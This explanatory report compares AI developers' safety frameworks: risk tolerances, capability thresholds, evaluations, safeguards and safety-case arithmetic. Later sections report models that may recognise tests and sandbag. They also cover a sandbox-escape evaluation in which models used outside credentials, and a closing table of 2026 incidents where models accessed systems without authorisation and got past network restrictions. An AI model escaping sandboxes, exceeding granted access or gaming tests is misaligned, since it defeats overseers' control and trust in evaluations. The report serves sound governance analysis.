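Of the two parts of a risk tolerance, probability and severity, the companies have mostly written down only the severity.

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), the August version that SaferAI scored, focuses on requests that pose a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's compliance document uses more than 50 deaths or $1 billion from a single incident. Those figures closely follow California's law on frontier AI, which, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, also counts serious injuries.

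| Document | Severity | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, August 2025 | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | "Foreseeable and non-trivial" |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None stated |
| OpenAI, compliance document, May 2026 | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses | "Foreseeable and material" |
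| Google DeepMind, version scored by SaferAI | "Severe harm", undefined | "Heightened risk" |
| Meta, version scored by SaferAI | Named catastrophic outcomes for each area of risk | None stated |

The financial damage thresholds in OpenAI's two documents differ by more than a hundredfold. The company says the documents serve different purposes and may define catastrophic risk differently. It uses the higher threshold to decide which dangers get the most attention under the Preparedness Framework, and says its other safety work covers smaller harms.

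These figures define how severe a harm must be but not how likely, so a company can't use them alone to decide when to stop. Suppose one model has a 1-in-10 chance of contributing to a thousand deaths in the next year, and another has a 1-in-10-million chance. A company that had defined only the severity could release either model without breaking its commitments, or reject both because neither probability is zero. The terms "non-trivial" and "material" exclude very remote risks, but one reader might set the threshold at 1% and another at one in a million.

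To set a usable limit, a developer also has to specify what the probability applies to. For a company that releases ten models a year, a limit of one in a thousand per model allows more risk than a limit of one in a thousand per year. Society faces the combined risk from all developers, which a limit on each company's models would not cap.

Stelling and colleagues gave no company more than 10% for expressing its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. Meta scored 75% for describing its tolerance in words, because it names the outcomes it wants to prevent. Google DeepMind scored 10% on the same criterion, and it explicitly sets no acceptance criteria for the risk of a misaligned model because the relevant thresholds are still exploratory. Google DeepMind (2025) says that version 3.0 of its framework describes "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", but a company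 can explain how it makes these determinations without saying how much risk it would accept.

OpenAI may be closer to setting a numerical limit on risk than its published text suggests. In its compliance document, the company says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Its account of how it decides includes neither these estimates nor the level of risk it would accept, so outsiders can't check whether the estimates fall within that level.

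### How nuclear power and aviation came to use numbers

Regulators in both industries have stated figures for acceptable risk. In its 1986 policy statement on safety goals, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission said that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to an average nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death. It set the same proportion for deaths from cancer. Accidents killed roughly five in every 10,000 Americans a year at the time, so the goal for accidental death is about five in ten million per year. The commission uses these goals to guide its rules and does not treat them as a legal limit on each plant.

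In civil aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on aircraft systems says that a failure that would destroy an airliner should have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency uses the same figure, and its guidance records the reasoning behind it. Serious accidents from operational and airframe causes had occurred about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems accounted for roughly a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, and assumed that an aircraft had about a hundred possible catastrophic failures:

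0.000001 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 0.000000001 per flight hour

The assumption of a hundred failures was arbitrary, but the accident rate came from experience. The rules also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, so the safety case does not depend entirely on the calculation.

Nuclear power had no comparable accident record when analysts began to estimate its risks. The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 combined the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves to estimate the probability of accidents that had never happened. In 1978 a review commissioned by the regulator supported the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its margins of error. The regulator withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partially melted down after a valve stuck and operators made mistakes. The study had identified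 small leaks and human error as important sources of risk, while regulators had concentrated on the rupture of large pipes. Interest in the method revived after the accident, and the regulator adopted the safety goals seven years later.

This history partly supports both sides of the argument over AI. The early probabilities were unreliable, but calculating them drew attention to the right kind of accident. However, nuclear engineers had test data on pumps and valves, while AI developers have no equally stable components to measure.

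### The dispute over numbers for AI

Campos and colleagues, whose 2025 paper supplied SaferAI's criteria, want AI developers to state the probability and severity of harm they will tolerate and derive their capability and safeguard thresholds from it. Stelling and colleagues point out that a written tolerance also makes it easier to see if a company later relaxes its standards.

Putting numbers on risks could also clarify disagreements inside a company. Two employees might argue over whether a safeguard is adequate even though both think it has a 5% chance of failing disastrously. They disagree about whether 5% is acceptable, which further testing of the model won't settle.

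Critics reply that the figures would be falsely precise. Nobody has a record of AI-caused catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, and a model's abilities can change faster than researchers can study them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a lack of stable scientific consensus and points out that most AI risk-management standards were written for systems with a narrow purpose. A company could also choose favourable assumptions and present the result as a calculation.

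Researchers at GovAI took a middle position in 2024, recommending that companies use risk estimates to help set capability thresholds but rely mainly on those thresholds to make decisions, because capabilities are easier to measure than risk. This limits how much a bad estimate can distort a release decision. The estimate still influences the threshold, so the company should publish it for others to challenge.

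Collman and colleagues argue that the charge of false confidence also applies to the existing frameworks. When a company guards against a list of foreseeable dangers and then continues development, they say, it is estimating that everything outside the list is acceptably unlikely, without publishing or defending that estimate. For example, Anthropic's March 2025 policy left out highly persuasive AI because the company did not understand it well enough. In their view, Anthropic could have justified the omission by showing that the risk was below some stated level, but not by citing a lack of understanding.

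They want a framework to estimate the chance that a company fails to anticipate a dangerous ability, fails to detect it, or cannot control it. When knowledge is poor, the estimate should be more uncertain. They cite NASA as publishing both its estimated chances of catastrophic failure and the levels at which it would halt.

Collman and colleagues' essay assessed five documents published between December 2023 and March 2025, all of which companies have since replaced. Some of their criticisms no longer fully apply. For instance, they accused several companies of treating test results as the most a model can do, but OpenAI's 2025 framework treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities. Their more basic complaint still holds for the documents that omit a probability. They think companies avoid honest estimates because the results would discourage investors and alarm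 governments. This explanation is harder to establish, because companies that doubted the value of such estimates would also omit them. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute made the narrower criticism that company leaders' warnings about existential risk had not led to quantitative safety plans.

A few researchers have tried to estimate the risks. In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median biosecurity expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year. The figure rose to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving, and fell back to 0.4% if safeguards were also strengthened. Most of the experts did not expect a model to match the virologists before 2030, but later testing found that one already had. The forecasts can help compare safeguards, but anyone who relied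 on the expected date would have acted too late.

Estimates like these can be very uncertain, because multiplying the probabilities also multiplies their errors. In the earlier invented example, suppose that the estimated chance of success at each of the three stages could be three times too high or too low. If all three errors were in the same direction, the true rate could be anywhere from one attack every 2,700 years to about one every four.

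Even that range would be enough for some decisions. If the company's limit were one attack every 10,000 years, the whole range would be too dangerous, and a more precise estimate would not change the decision. If the limit were one every 1,000 years, the estimate would not show whether the risk was acceptable, and the company would need a rule for acting under uncertainty. OpenAI already has such a rule for capabilities. It has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. Under a similar rule for risk, the company would hold a model back until the upper end of the estimate fell below the limit, but it would first have to state the limit.

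## Capability thresholds and the tests behind them

Companies have not stated how much risk they will accept, so their decisions depend largely on capability thresholds. They have to judge from test scores whether a model has reached a threshold, because no test measures this directly, and the tests are often too weak to support that judgment. Companies also define their thresholds differently.

### From a test score to a finding

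OpenAI first defines a threat, then chooses tests as proxies for it. Its "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons concerns whether a model could help a novice create a known threat. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because the potential harm is greater, and it treats the results as indicators for chemical weapons too. A model that was much better at chemistry than at biology could therefore reach the threshold without the main tests detecting it.

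A test can also be much easier than a real attack. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a common cybersecurity test, the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Neither score shows whether a model has reached OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks, which requires it to automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or automate the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that attackers could use.

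The result also depends on elicitation, including how many attempts the testers allow. Suppose a model succeeds in 20% of its attempts and each attempt is independent of the others. Its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

A company that reported only the 20% would understate the danger from an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed.

Even a good test covers only the model being tested, so the company also needs a safety margin. Stelling and colleagues argue that thresholds should include one because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. Suppose, hypothetically, that a score of 80% means a model is dangerous and that scores rise by up to 15 points between rounds of testing. The company would have to act at 65%, because a model could otherwise pass 80% before the next round.

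Finally, developers must decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews a Capabilities Report on this question. OpenAI releases models too often for experts to examine each one at length, so it relies on automated tests, with occasional expert "deep dives" to check that the tests measure the right things. Anthropic leaves more open, writing that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" about which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It acknowledges the drawback that two developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

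### The thresholds side by side

The table compares five companies' thresholds for three risks. xAI has since replaced the version shown.

| Company and version | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattack | AI that speeds up AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices making known threats. Critical: enables an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human intervention | High: automates whole operations, or the discovery and use of vulnerabilities. Critical: does this with unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or plans and carries out novel attacks from a broad goal | High: worth a skilled engineering assistant for every researcher. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in "1/5th the wall-clock time" |
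| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | CB-1: significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds. CB-2: can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts on novel weapons | No threshold | Can replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or "dramatic acceleration" of progress |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0, September 2025 | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm | Has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past; at a further level, can automate a whole research team |
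| Meta, version 2, April 2026 | Would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario | Would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario | Not a separate risk area |
| xAI, August 2025 | The deployed system must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests | No separate capability level | No threshold |

xAI's figure is easy to check, but it measures how often the finished product refuses, which is a matter of safeguards. A highly capable model could meet the limit because it had been trained to refuse, and the result would no longer apply if a thief removed that training. Only OpenAI and Anthropic put a number on a capability, and they do so only for AI research.

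The companies also use different baselines to measure how much a model helps. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing it with the best AI of 2023. A fixed baseline keeps the threshold from rising as models improve. If a company compared each model with the tools available at the time, every generation might add only a little help, and none would cross the threshold.

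The companies also have different harms in mind. OpenAI compares a new biological threat with a US government category that includes anthrax, while Anthropic is concerned about weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19. A new agent as deadly as anthrax but unable to spread between people might meet OpenAI's description but not Anthropic's.

### Two, three or five times as fast

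The thresholds for AI research are easier to compare because both specify a rate of progress. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it causes a generation of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. The faster pace has to last for several months.

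Anthropic's threshold for automated research requires the company to observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would see without significant AI contributions to research. The new rate must also be twice the fastest it has observed without such contributions over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

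Suppose AI makes progress three times as fast, so that a 20-week generation takes just under seven weeks. That would be fast enough for Anthropic's threshold if the other conditions held, but too slow for OpenAI's. Anthropic's own example shows how large the difference is. In a normal year, it supposes, developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, a combined gain of 9 times. At higher speeds, the yearly gain would be:

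| Pace | Calculation | Gain in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9¹ | 9 times |
| Twice as fast | 9² | 81 times |
| Three times as fast | 9³ | 729 times |
| Five times as fast | 9⁵ | 59,049 times |

The companies' different baselines complicate the comparison. OpenAI always compares against the 2024 pace, while Anthropic's baseline rises if progress speeds up for reasons other than AI, such as extra staff or computing power. If the pace without AI's help had risen by half since 2024, three times the 2024 pace would be twice Anthropic's baseline, and anything slower would cross neither threshold.

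A model can also qualify without a measured speed-up. OpenAI counts a superhuman research agent as Critical, and Anthropic's threshold also covers models that could replace its whole research staff at no more than five times the cost. OpenAI's High threshold, an assistant for every researcher, would probably be reached well before a threefold speed-up, but it requires only stronger security. At Critical, OpenAI is supposed to stop development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

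Anthropic had to apply its threshold in autumn 2026. In August it reported that the available indicators pointed to a less than twofold speed-up. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR reviewed the claim with access to a private version of the report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

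METR also spent 11 weeks studying the pace of research at Anthropic. It estimated that the company's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

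All of these estimates are well below OpenAI's factor of five, but some are above Anthropic's factor of two and others are below it. Employees using the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, which shows why Anthropic's policy separates productivity from progress. Doubling what researchers put in does not necessarily double the rate at which models improve.

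On 9 November, Anthropic published a system card (a report on a model's tests and risks) for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic did not think the model had met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. The next day, in a stock-market filing quoted by Zinner, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

The two statements are compatible, because the policy allows a finding based on an expected doubling and one model need not account for the whole trend. Acting on a forecast also makes sense when benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them. But outsiders cannot check the forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish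 defended the redactions, arguing that explaining what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster, according to a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### Similar models, different classifications

In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported how two models had performed on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of the attack in three of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be due to chance.

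GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview performed about equally on the cyber range, but a reader could not have told this from their formal classifications. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High for cybersecurity but not Critical, and released it generally with safeguards. It had some reason to think the result fell short of Critical, because the range had no defenders trying to stop the attack. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so Mythos Preview received no cyber level, but Anthropic was more restrictive than OpenAI and gave access only to selected organisations that would use the model for defence.

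OpenAI made its first Critical finding a few months later, for GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, after several days of internal tests and assessments by experts, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. OpenAI tested further, and on 1 September *Path to Astra* announced that the model met the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

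Later that month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which it classed as having reached CB-1, the lower of its two biological levels, but not CB-2. Astra was at the top of OpenAI's cyber scale, but the two ratings don't show which model is more dangerous, or whether Opus 5.5 would have been Critical under OpenAI's cyber threshold.

Published scores don't show this either. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports an Anthropic test that used 1,829 known software vulnerabilities. Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3% of them with its safeguards disabled, and Mythos 5.2 later rediscovered 89.6%. But OpenAI's threshold concerns unknown flaws and working attacks. Anthropic still restricts dangerous cyber requests in Fable 5.2, the widely available version of the model, but it has no cyber threshold, so it has not told outsiders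 in advance what level of ability would make it do more.

Anthropic also needs a lot of judgement even where it has a threshold, as with Mythos 5.2. To decide whether the model had reached CB-2, Anthropic had experts use it on two demanding scientific problems, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths. Each problem had 16 participants, and 13 on the first and 14 on the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5.

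Those results suggest that the model helps considerably, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model often misjudged how new or relevant an idea was. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached CB-2. The blogger thezvi, who reproduces these results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but asks what higher number would have changed it. He calls the classifications "a function of vibes", though he thinks they are usually right. His question matters because the next model may save experts more time and still score badly on feasibility, and Anthropic would then have to decide which measure counts for more.

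### Why the tests leave so much open

Some tests stop being useful as models improve. A model that fails an easy test is unlikely to manage the harder real task, so failure can show that it is not dangerous. Passing is much weaker evidence of whether the model is dangerous. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy in the areas its framework tracks. That argument no longer works once models do well on the tests. A test also becomes saturated when scores approach the maximum, and can no longer distinguish a model that has just reached a threshold from one far beyond it. A score of 89.6% on Anthropic's vulnerability test leaves little room to measure the company's next models.

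Harder tests take longer to build, and a model that recognises it is being tested might deliberately do badly on a test of capability or behave unusually well on a test of conduct. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 expressed suspicion that they were in a test more often than any other recent Claude model did, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its assessment that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

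One of Anthropic's recent results is hard to interpret for this reason. The company put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and gave them more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of cases and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The newer model may be much less inclined to escape, or it may have recognised more of the tasks as tests. Besides such tests, Anthropic draws on monitoring during training, transcripts of internal use and interpretability research, which examines what happens inside a model.

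Companies also differ in how well they draw out a model's abilities. In the CB-2 exercise, teams reported significant problems, partly caused by the software and tools they used to access Mythos 5.2. A better-equipped team might have gotten more help from the same model. Two companies could test equally capable models against the same threshold and reach different findings because one prepared its tests more thoroughly. Results also depend on which version of a model is tested. According to thezvi, METR received an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the version Anthropic released.

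For biological weapons, the most direct evidence would come from a human uplift trial, which compares people who do a task with a model's help to people who do it without. Such trials are rare because they need laboratories, many volunteers and a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one. Hong and colleagues ran one between June and August 2025 and published it in 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models, and gave them five laboratory tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence.

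The main outcome was completing the core of that process. About four people in the group with models succeeded (5.2%), against about five in the internet group (6.6%). The trial therefore found no significant benefit from models, but these numbers are too small to rule out a moderate effect. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, though this difference was not statistically significant either. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so models could have lowered a novice's chances or more than doubled them.

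The trial is still valuable because it shows that good scores on written biology tests don't necessarily mean large gains in a laboratory. But it used models from mid-2025, and companies had released several newer generations by the end of 2026. Such a trial takes months to run and analyse, so a company can't use one to decide whether to release a model next week.

### Acting when a capability cannot be ruled out

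Companies have responded by placing models in higher risk categories as a precaution. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its stronger biological protections to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. OpenAI warned about its upcoming models' biological abilities that June and rated ChatGPT Agent High in July. By December it was planning and testing as though each new model could reach High for cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* reports that the August announcement about Astra followed the approach OpenAI had taken to biology in 2025.

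This is sensible when evidence takes a long time to gather and a mistake could kill many people. Hong and colleagues were still running their trial when OpenAI rated ChatGPT Agent. If OpenAI had waited for the results, it would have released the model without the protections and then learned that the trial's main outcome was inconclusive. With Astra, OpenAI took precautions first and confirmed the finding 25 days later. The main drawback is for legitimate users, because filters that stop weapons research also stop some ordinary biology. Fable 5.2, for example, blocks most biology research tasks.

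A company that acts when it "cannot rule out" a capability must decide how much evidence would rule it out. A 5% chance that the model has the capability might worry one company and satisfy another. A company that tests very little can rule out almost nothing, and one that relies on a few easy tests may rule out too much. Outsiders who see only the resulting label cannot tell whether the company has demonstrated the capability or only suspects it. A company could make the practice predictable by stating in advance how confident it must be and which tests could provide that confidence.

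Companies also don't apply the precautionary "cannot rule out" rule to every risk. Under Anthropic's policy, the threshold for AI research is met when the company determines that the conditions hold. METR thought it plausible that the July models had crossed it. That would have been enough under a "cannot rule out" rule, but Anthropic did not make the finding until November. The choice between the two approaches can therefore matter as much as the wording of the threshold. Neither approach is unreasonable. Treating every plausible speed-up as a crossing would cause false alarms, while waiting for a determination may mean acting late.

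OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November 2026 that developers use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure for comparing models. A lower score means the model gives a higher probability to the text that actually comes next. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports logarithmic scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 40% for each piece of text. A model at about 0.76, or 47%, began solving open mathematics problems, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, or about 50%.

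A company can calculate perplexity without recruiting volunteers or building a simulated network, and the score keeps changing after models have saturated many ordinary tests. Pachocki acknowledges that developers use different data, that the lowest achievable score is unknown, and that perplexity does not translate directly into performance on particular tasks. A model can also become more capable by reasoning at length before it answers, even if its perplexity does not improve. OpenAI's figures come from its own private code, so a rival could not reproduce them without access to that code.

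OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes combining perplexity with other evaluations, and acknowledges that interpreting shared standards will require some judgement. A common perplexity limit could make several companies stop at a similar level of general ability, but they would still need the biological and cyber tests to find out whether a model at that level could help a novice make a weapon.

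## Safeguards, security and the proof that they are enough

Once a model reaches a capability threshold, its developer has to show that the protections are strong enough. The companies give the most detail on containment measures, which guard against theft and escape. They give less on deployment safeguards against misuse, and the least on assurance processes, which should show that a model will not itself cause harm. No framework contains an argument that its protections would keep the risk below a stated level.

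### What the companies promise

The table shows how four companies describe their protections, in the versions that Stelling and colleagues scored. Anthropic and Meta have since replaced theirs.

| Company | Containment measures | Deployment safeguards | Assurance process |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Detailed at High, not at Critical | "Potential safeguards" at High, with no firm promise to use them | Five properties that the process should establish, with no way to measure them |
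| Anthropic | Detailed for its basic standard, outcomes only for the next one up | Detailed for its basic standard, outcomes only for the next one up | An intention to develop one |
| Google DeepMind | RAND security levels matched to its thresholds | Measures it "may include" once a model reaches a misuse threshold | Research on models at its highest misalignment level |
| Meta | At Critical, access for "a small number of experts" | Enough to reduce risk to "moderate levels" | A warning that deception could undermine test results |

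The frameworks tend to give less detail about protections at the higher risk levels. Anthropic listed security measures in six categories for its basic standard, from its offices to its suppliers, but for the next standard it gave only the results it wanted. G42 defined deployment safeguards for only the first three of its four levels. Companies naturally know more about protecting the models they already have, but a failure would do the most damage at the higher levels.

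OpenAI's framework had not set out the security that a Critical model needed, so the company worked this out while developing GPT-6 Astra, its first such model. The measures included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger encryption of the model's weights, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI also stopped any work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements.

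Amazon scored 74% for its containment measures, the highest score any company received for any of the three kinds of protection. It describes its security over nearly three pages, names its encryption standards, and explains how staff decide whether the measures are sufficient. It also checks some of the measures with formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a system behaves as specified. Microsoft came next with 49%. Naver and xAI both scored zero, and xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards".

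Amazon's list is easy to audit, because an inspector can check whether the company uses the encryption it names, but the list doesn't specify which attackers the measures would stop. G42 did better on that separate question, scoring 90%, because it states for each level how unlikely a theft should be and which kinds of thief it means. OpenAI scored 10% because it declined to say how much security would be enough.

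OpenAI gave the clearest description of what deployment safeguards must achieve. They should withstand attempts to get around them, detect harmful use, and limit the riskiest abilities to vetted users. Anthropic wanted it to be "highly unlikely" that people with realistic resources could consistently get dangerous help from a widely available model. Neither company put a number on its goal. Stelling and colleagues scored no company above 10% for a measurable safeguard threshold, such as a limit of 1% on successful jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

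That mark seems fair even though xAI set a limit of 1 in 20 restricted requests, because xAI did not show why that limit would be strict enough. Nobody can judge that without knowing how many people will try such requests and how much harm a successful one could do.

Assurance processes scored worst, with a median of 6%. OpenAI scored highest, at 30%. One of the five properties it lists is that a model cannot carry out tasks autonomously, but OpenAI does not specify which tasks or how badly a model would have to fail at them. Eight of the twelve companies set no target for assurance. Only Google DeepMind explicitly acknowledged that evidence for assurance rests on assumptions, for example about what a model is inclined to do.

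The reason is partly technical. A company can test a filter by attacking it, and a successful attack is easy to recognise. No equivalent test exists for a model's intentions, because a model that behaves well in a test may have detected that it was being tested. That is why the companies have no number to offer, but they could still say what evidence they would accept and what they would do if they lacked it.

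### RAND's security levels

The nearest thing to a shared yardstick for any of these protections is a scale that RAND published in 2024, in a report on protecting model weights. It has five levels, each defined by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably keep from stealing the weights:

- **Level 1:** amateurs.
- **Level 2:** professional hackers looking for easy targets.
- **Level 3:** criminal organisations and the company's own insiders.
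- **Level 4:** routine operations by the most capable states.
- **Level 5:** the same states' highest-priority operations.

Two companies that claim Level 3 security are claiming the same thing, even if their systems have little in common. The levels also let a developer explain its choice in terms of who would want to steal the model. Google DeepMind, for example, calls for much stronger security once a model can speed up AI research, because a thief could use it to build more powerful models.

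Few companies use the scale in this way. Google DeepMind was one of two with any marks for a quantitative containment threshold, and it earned them largely by citing RAND. The levels are only a ranking, so "quantitative" overstates their precision. A developer at Level 4 has not stated how likely a theft is in a given year, so nobody can use the level directly in a risk calculation.

RAND's scale also measures only protection against people who break in to steal the weights, which is half of what containment is for. A company could reach a high level on the scale and still have a model it was testing get out to the internet on its own.

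### Joining the two thresholds with a safety case

In a safety case, the company would explain why a safeguard threshold is strict enough for the capability threshold that triggers it. Once a model passes the capability threshold, the company can no longer argue that the model would help an attacker too little to matter, so it has to argue that its safeguards stop nearly all attempts at misuse. How many they must stop depends on the number of attempts, how much the model would help each one, and the risk tolerance.

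Here is how the calculation might go, with invented figures. A company will accept a chance of 1 in 10,000 per year that its model enables a catastrophic biological attack. It estimates that 50 groups a year will make a serious attempt, and that unrestricted help from the model would add 0.1 percentage points to each group's chance of success. Without safeguards, the added risk would be:

50 × 0.1% = 5% a year

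The tolerance is 0.01% a year, so the safeguards may let through at most this share of the attempts:

0.01% ÷ 5% = 0.2%

A filter that stopped 95% of attempts would not meet the safeguard threshold, because the 5% it let through would leave a risk of 0.25% a year, 25 times the acceptable level.

The company then has to prove that its safeguards meet the threshold. If they really let through 0.2% of attempts, the chance that testers would fail 1,500 times in a row is about 5%:

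0.998¹⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

About 1,500 independent attempts without a success would show, with 95% confidence, that the true success rate is no higher than 0.2%. If one attempt succeeded, the company would need roughly 2,400 attempts in total to support the same claim.

The answer depends heavily on figures that nobody knows well. The next table shows how it changes when the number of serious attempts is ten times higher or lower and everything else stays the same.

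| Serious attempts a year | Attacks expected without safeguards | Share the safeguards may let through | Test attempts needed without a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | One in 200 years | 2% | About 150 |
| 50 | One in 20 years | 0.2% | About 1,500 |
| 500 | One in 2 years | 0.02% | About 15,000 |

The estimated number of attempts could well be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, because groups planning such attacks hide them. A company that assumed five attempts could finish its testing in a few days and believe it had met its tolerance, while one that assumed 500 might never finish. The calculation can't show which assumption is right, but with a written safety case, a government that knew more about how many such groups exist could at least correct the estimate.

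The definition of an attempt is just as important. The 0.2% applies to a group's whole effort, and a determined group will keep trying after a refusal. If a filter let through 0.2% of individual requests and a group could make 100 independent ones, its chance of getting through at least once would be about 18%. If 5% of restricted requests were answered, as under a limit like xAI's, that chance would be over 99%. A company can lower these chances by detecting repeated attempts and closing the account, so the safety case has to cover monitoring as well as the filter.

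Testers also have to try different approaches, because sending 1,500 versions of the same prompt is closer to running one test than 1,500. A result can also become obsolete overnight if someone publishes a working jailbreak. Anthropic's version 2.2 partly addressed this problem by requiring the company to specify in advance what evidence would show that a deployed system was still within the accepted range, and to keep reviewing it.

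Finally, a thief who has the weights can remove the filters. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone steals the model and shares it with all 50 groups. That alone would add 1% × 5% = 0.05% a year to the risk, five times the whole tolerance. Deployment safeguards could not make up for this, so the company would have to count theft and misuse against the same tolerance.

No company has published a calculation like this. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%, for connecting its two kinds of threshold, mainly because it links its security levels to particular threats. OpenAI has part of the procedure. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, staff set out a model's protections and the evidence for them in a Safeguards Report, which the Safety Advisory Group reads alongside the report on the model's capabilities. The group can compare the two, but without a stated tolerance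 it has to decide for itself how good the safeguards need to be.

### The incidents of 2026

The worked example assumes that the danger comes from outsiders using a finished model. But in 2026, models caused trouble on outside systems while their developers were still training or testing them.

| Date | Developer | What happened | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Agents were active inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days | Internal cybersecurity test |
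| Disclosed 30 July | Anthropic | Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents | Cybersecurity tests in an outside firm's environment |
| Disclosed 4 August | Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet | Test by the UK AI Security Institute |
| 20 September | OpenAI | A model got past network restrictions and used an outside chatbot | Training |
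| Disclosed 9 October | Anthropic | Models ran commands on a university's server and submitted real forms, some on government websites | Internal tests and use |

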